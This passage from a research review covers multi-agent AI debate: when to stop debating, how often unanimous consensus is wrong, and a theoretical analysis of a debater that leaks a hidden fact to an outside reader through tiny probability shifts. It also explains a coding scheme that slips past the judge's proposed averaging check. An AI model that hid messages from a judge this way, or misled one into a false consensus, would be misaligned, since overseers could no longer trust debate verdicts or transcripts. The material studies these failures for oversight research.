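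None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The savings are also measured against a debate that was no more accurate than a single vote, which took fewer calls than Wald's test on both datasets. Morandi did not test agents that try to mislead the judge. Such an agent could end a debate early by making a wrong answer look like a consensus.

*Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to decide after each round whether the debate should continue, and to give the final answer when it ends. With debaters based on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 29.4% with the trained moderator, 13.8% with the same moderator before training, and 14.4% with majority voting. On GSM8K, the three figures were within half a percentage point of each other. Because the moderator also chooses the answer, better decisions about when to stop may explain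 little of the gain. The training also used problems with known answers, and developers lack such answers for the tasks that most need oversight.

### Agreement is a poor signal to stop

Many systems end a debate when all the agents agree. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, measured how often the agreed answer is wrong, using three different models and ten-option questions from professional fields. Of the questions on which the models initially disagreed, 23.9% ended in a unanimous wrong answer. In the worst field, stopping at consensus led to errors on 32.1% of questions.

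Part of the reason is that agents copy each other. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among three copies of a model with runs in which the copies reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Debate increased the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and was at most about one point more accurate than a vote among independent copies. Agreement among three agents after a debate was little better as evidence than one independent opinion. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) made a similar comparison with teams of ten and found that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as working alone, with equal or lower accuracy.

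Wang and colleagues propose using human time on the doubtful cases instead. The system averages the probabilities that the models give each option and keeps every option above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off on questions with known answers so that the right option is kept at least 95% of the time. If only one option remains, the system acts on it; otherwise, a person chooses among those left. After the last round, this rule would have sent 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers to a person. Simpler cut-offs on the averaged probabilities caught about as many, but without the 95% guarantee.

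That guarantee holds only for a round chosen in advance. A system that stops at the first round with a single remaining option may stop because the right option has just dropped out. With a 5% chance of losing the right option in each of four rounds, the overall chance of losing it could be as high as 20%. Wang and colleagues tested this stopping rule but give no guarantee for it.

### What a winning debater can convey

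Extra rounds also have a drawback that verdict accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose Alice is debating whether a bridge is unsafe. She can prove that it is, while choosing which true evidence to present so that the judge also blames poor maintenance, which nobody asked about. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses this freedom in the debate protocol for uncertain judgements, where Alice states a probability at every step of a computation.

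In the model, Alice wants to reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact. She raises every probability slightly if the fact is true and lowers it by the same amount if it is false. With a Lipschitz constant of K = 1, the judge's test tolerates an error of 1/600. A shift of less than 1/2,400 changes her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. The information about the fact in the transcript grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the shift, until the transcript reveals the fact completely.

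At that size the leak is slow. Suppose the true probabilities are all close to one half, and a reader knows both them and Alice's code. The reader could guess the hidden fact correctly about 80% of the time after a million steps, and about 95% after four million. Debates in words are far shorter, but the protocol is meant for very long computations. The theorem measures the information in the transcript, whether or not a human judge would notice it. In ordinary debates, where Alice can choose freely among true statements, each round could convey much more.

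The proposed remedy lets Bob make a second kind of challenge, claiming that Alice's probabilities have been off in the same direction, on average, over the last W steps. The judge then estimates the right probability for each of those steps and checks the average error. Random errors partly cancel in the average, so the smallest average error the judge can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√W.

Detecting a shift of 1/2,400 takes a window of 256 steps. With that window, Alice wins at most 0.7% of the time if she uses such a shift, and an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. But a challenge takes about 11 billion samples of the judge's opinion, while a challenge to one step takes 20 million. Making the window four times longer halves the detectable shift and cuts the leak per step to a quarter, but takes slightly more than four times as many samples. The debaters'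 own sampling at each step stays the same.

The check detects only shifts that persist in one direction. Alice could agree on a code with the reader in which she raises the odd-numbered probabilities and lowers the even-numbered ones if the fact is true, and does the opposite if it is false. The average error would then be close to zero, but the transcript would still reveal just as much to the reader. Shorter debates, coarser probabilities and restricted access to transcripts might also limit the leak, but nobody has worked out how they would affect the verdicts' accuracy.
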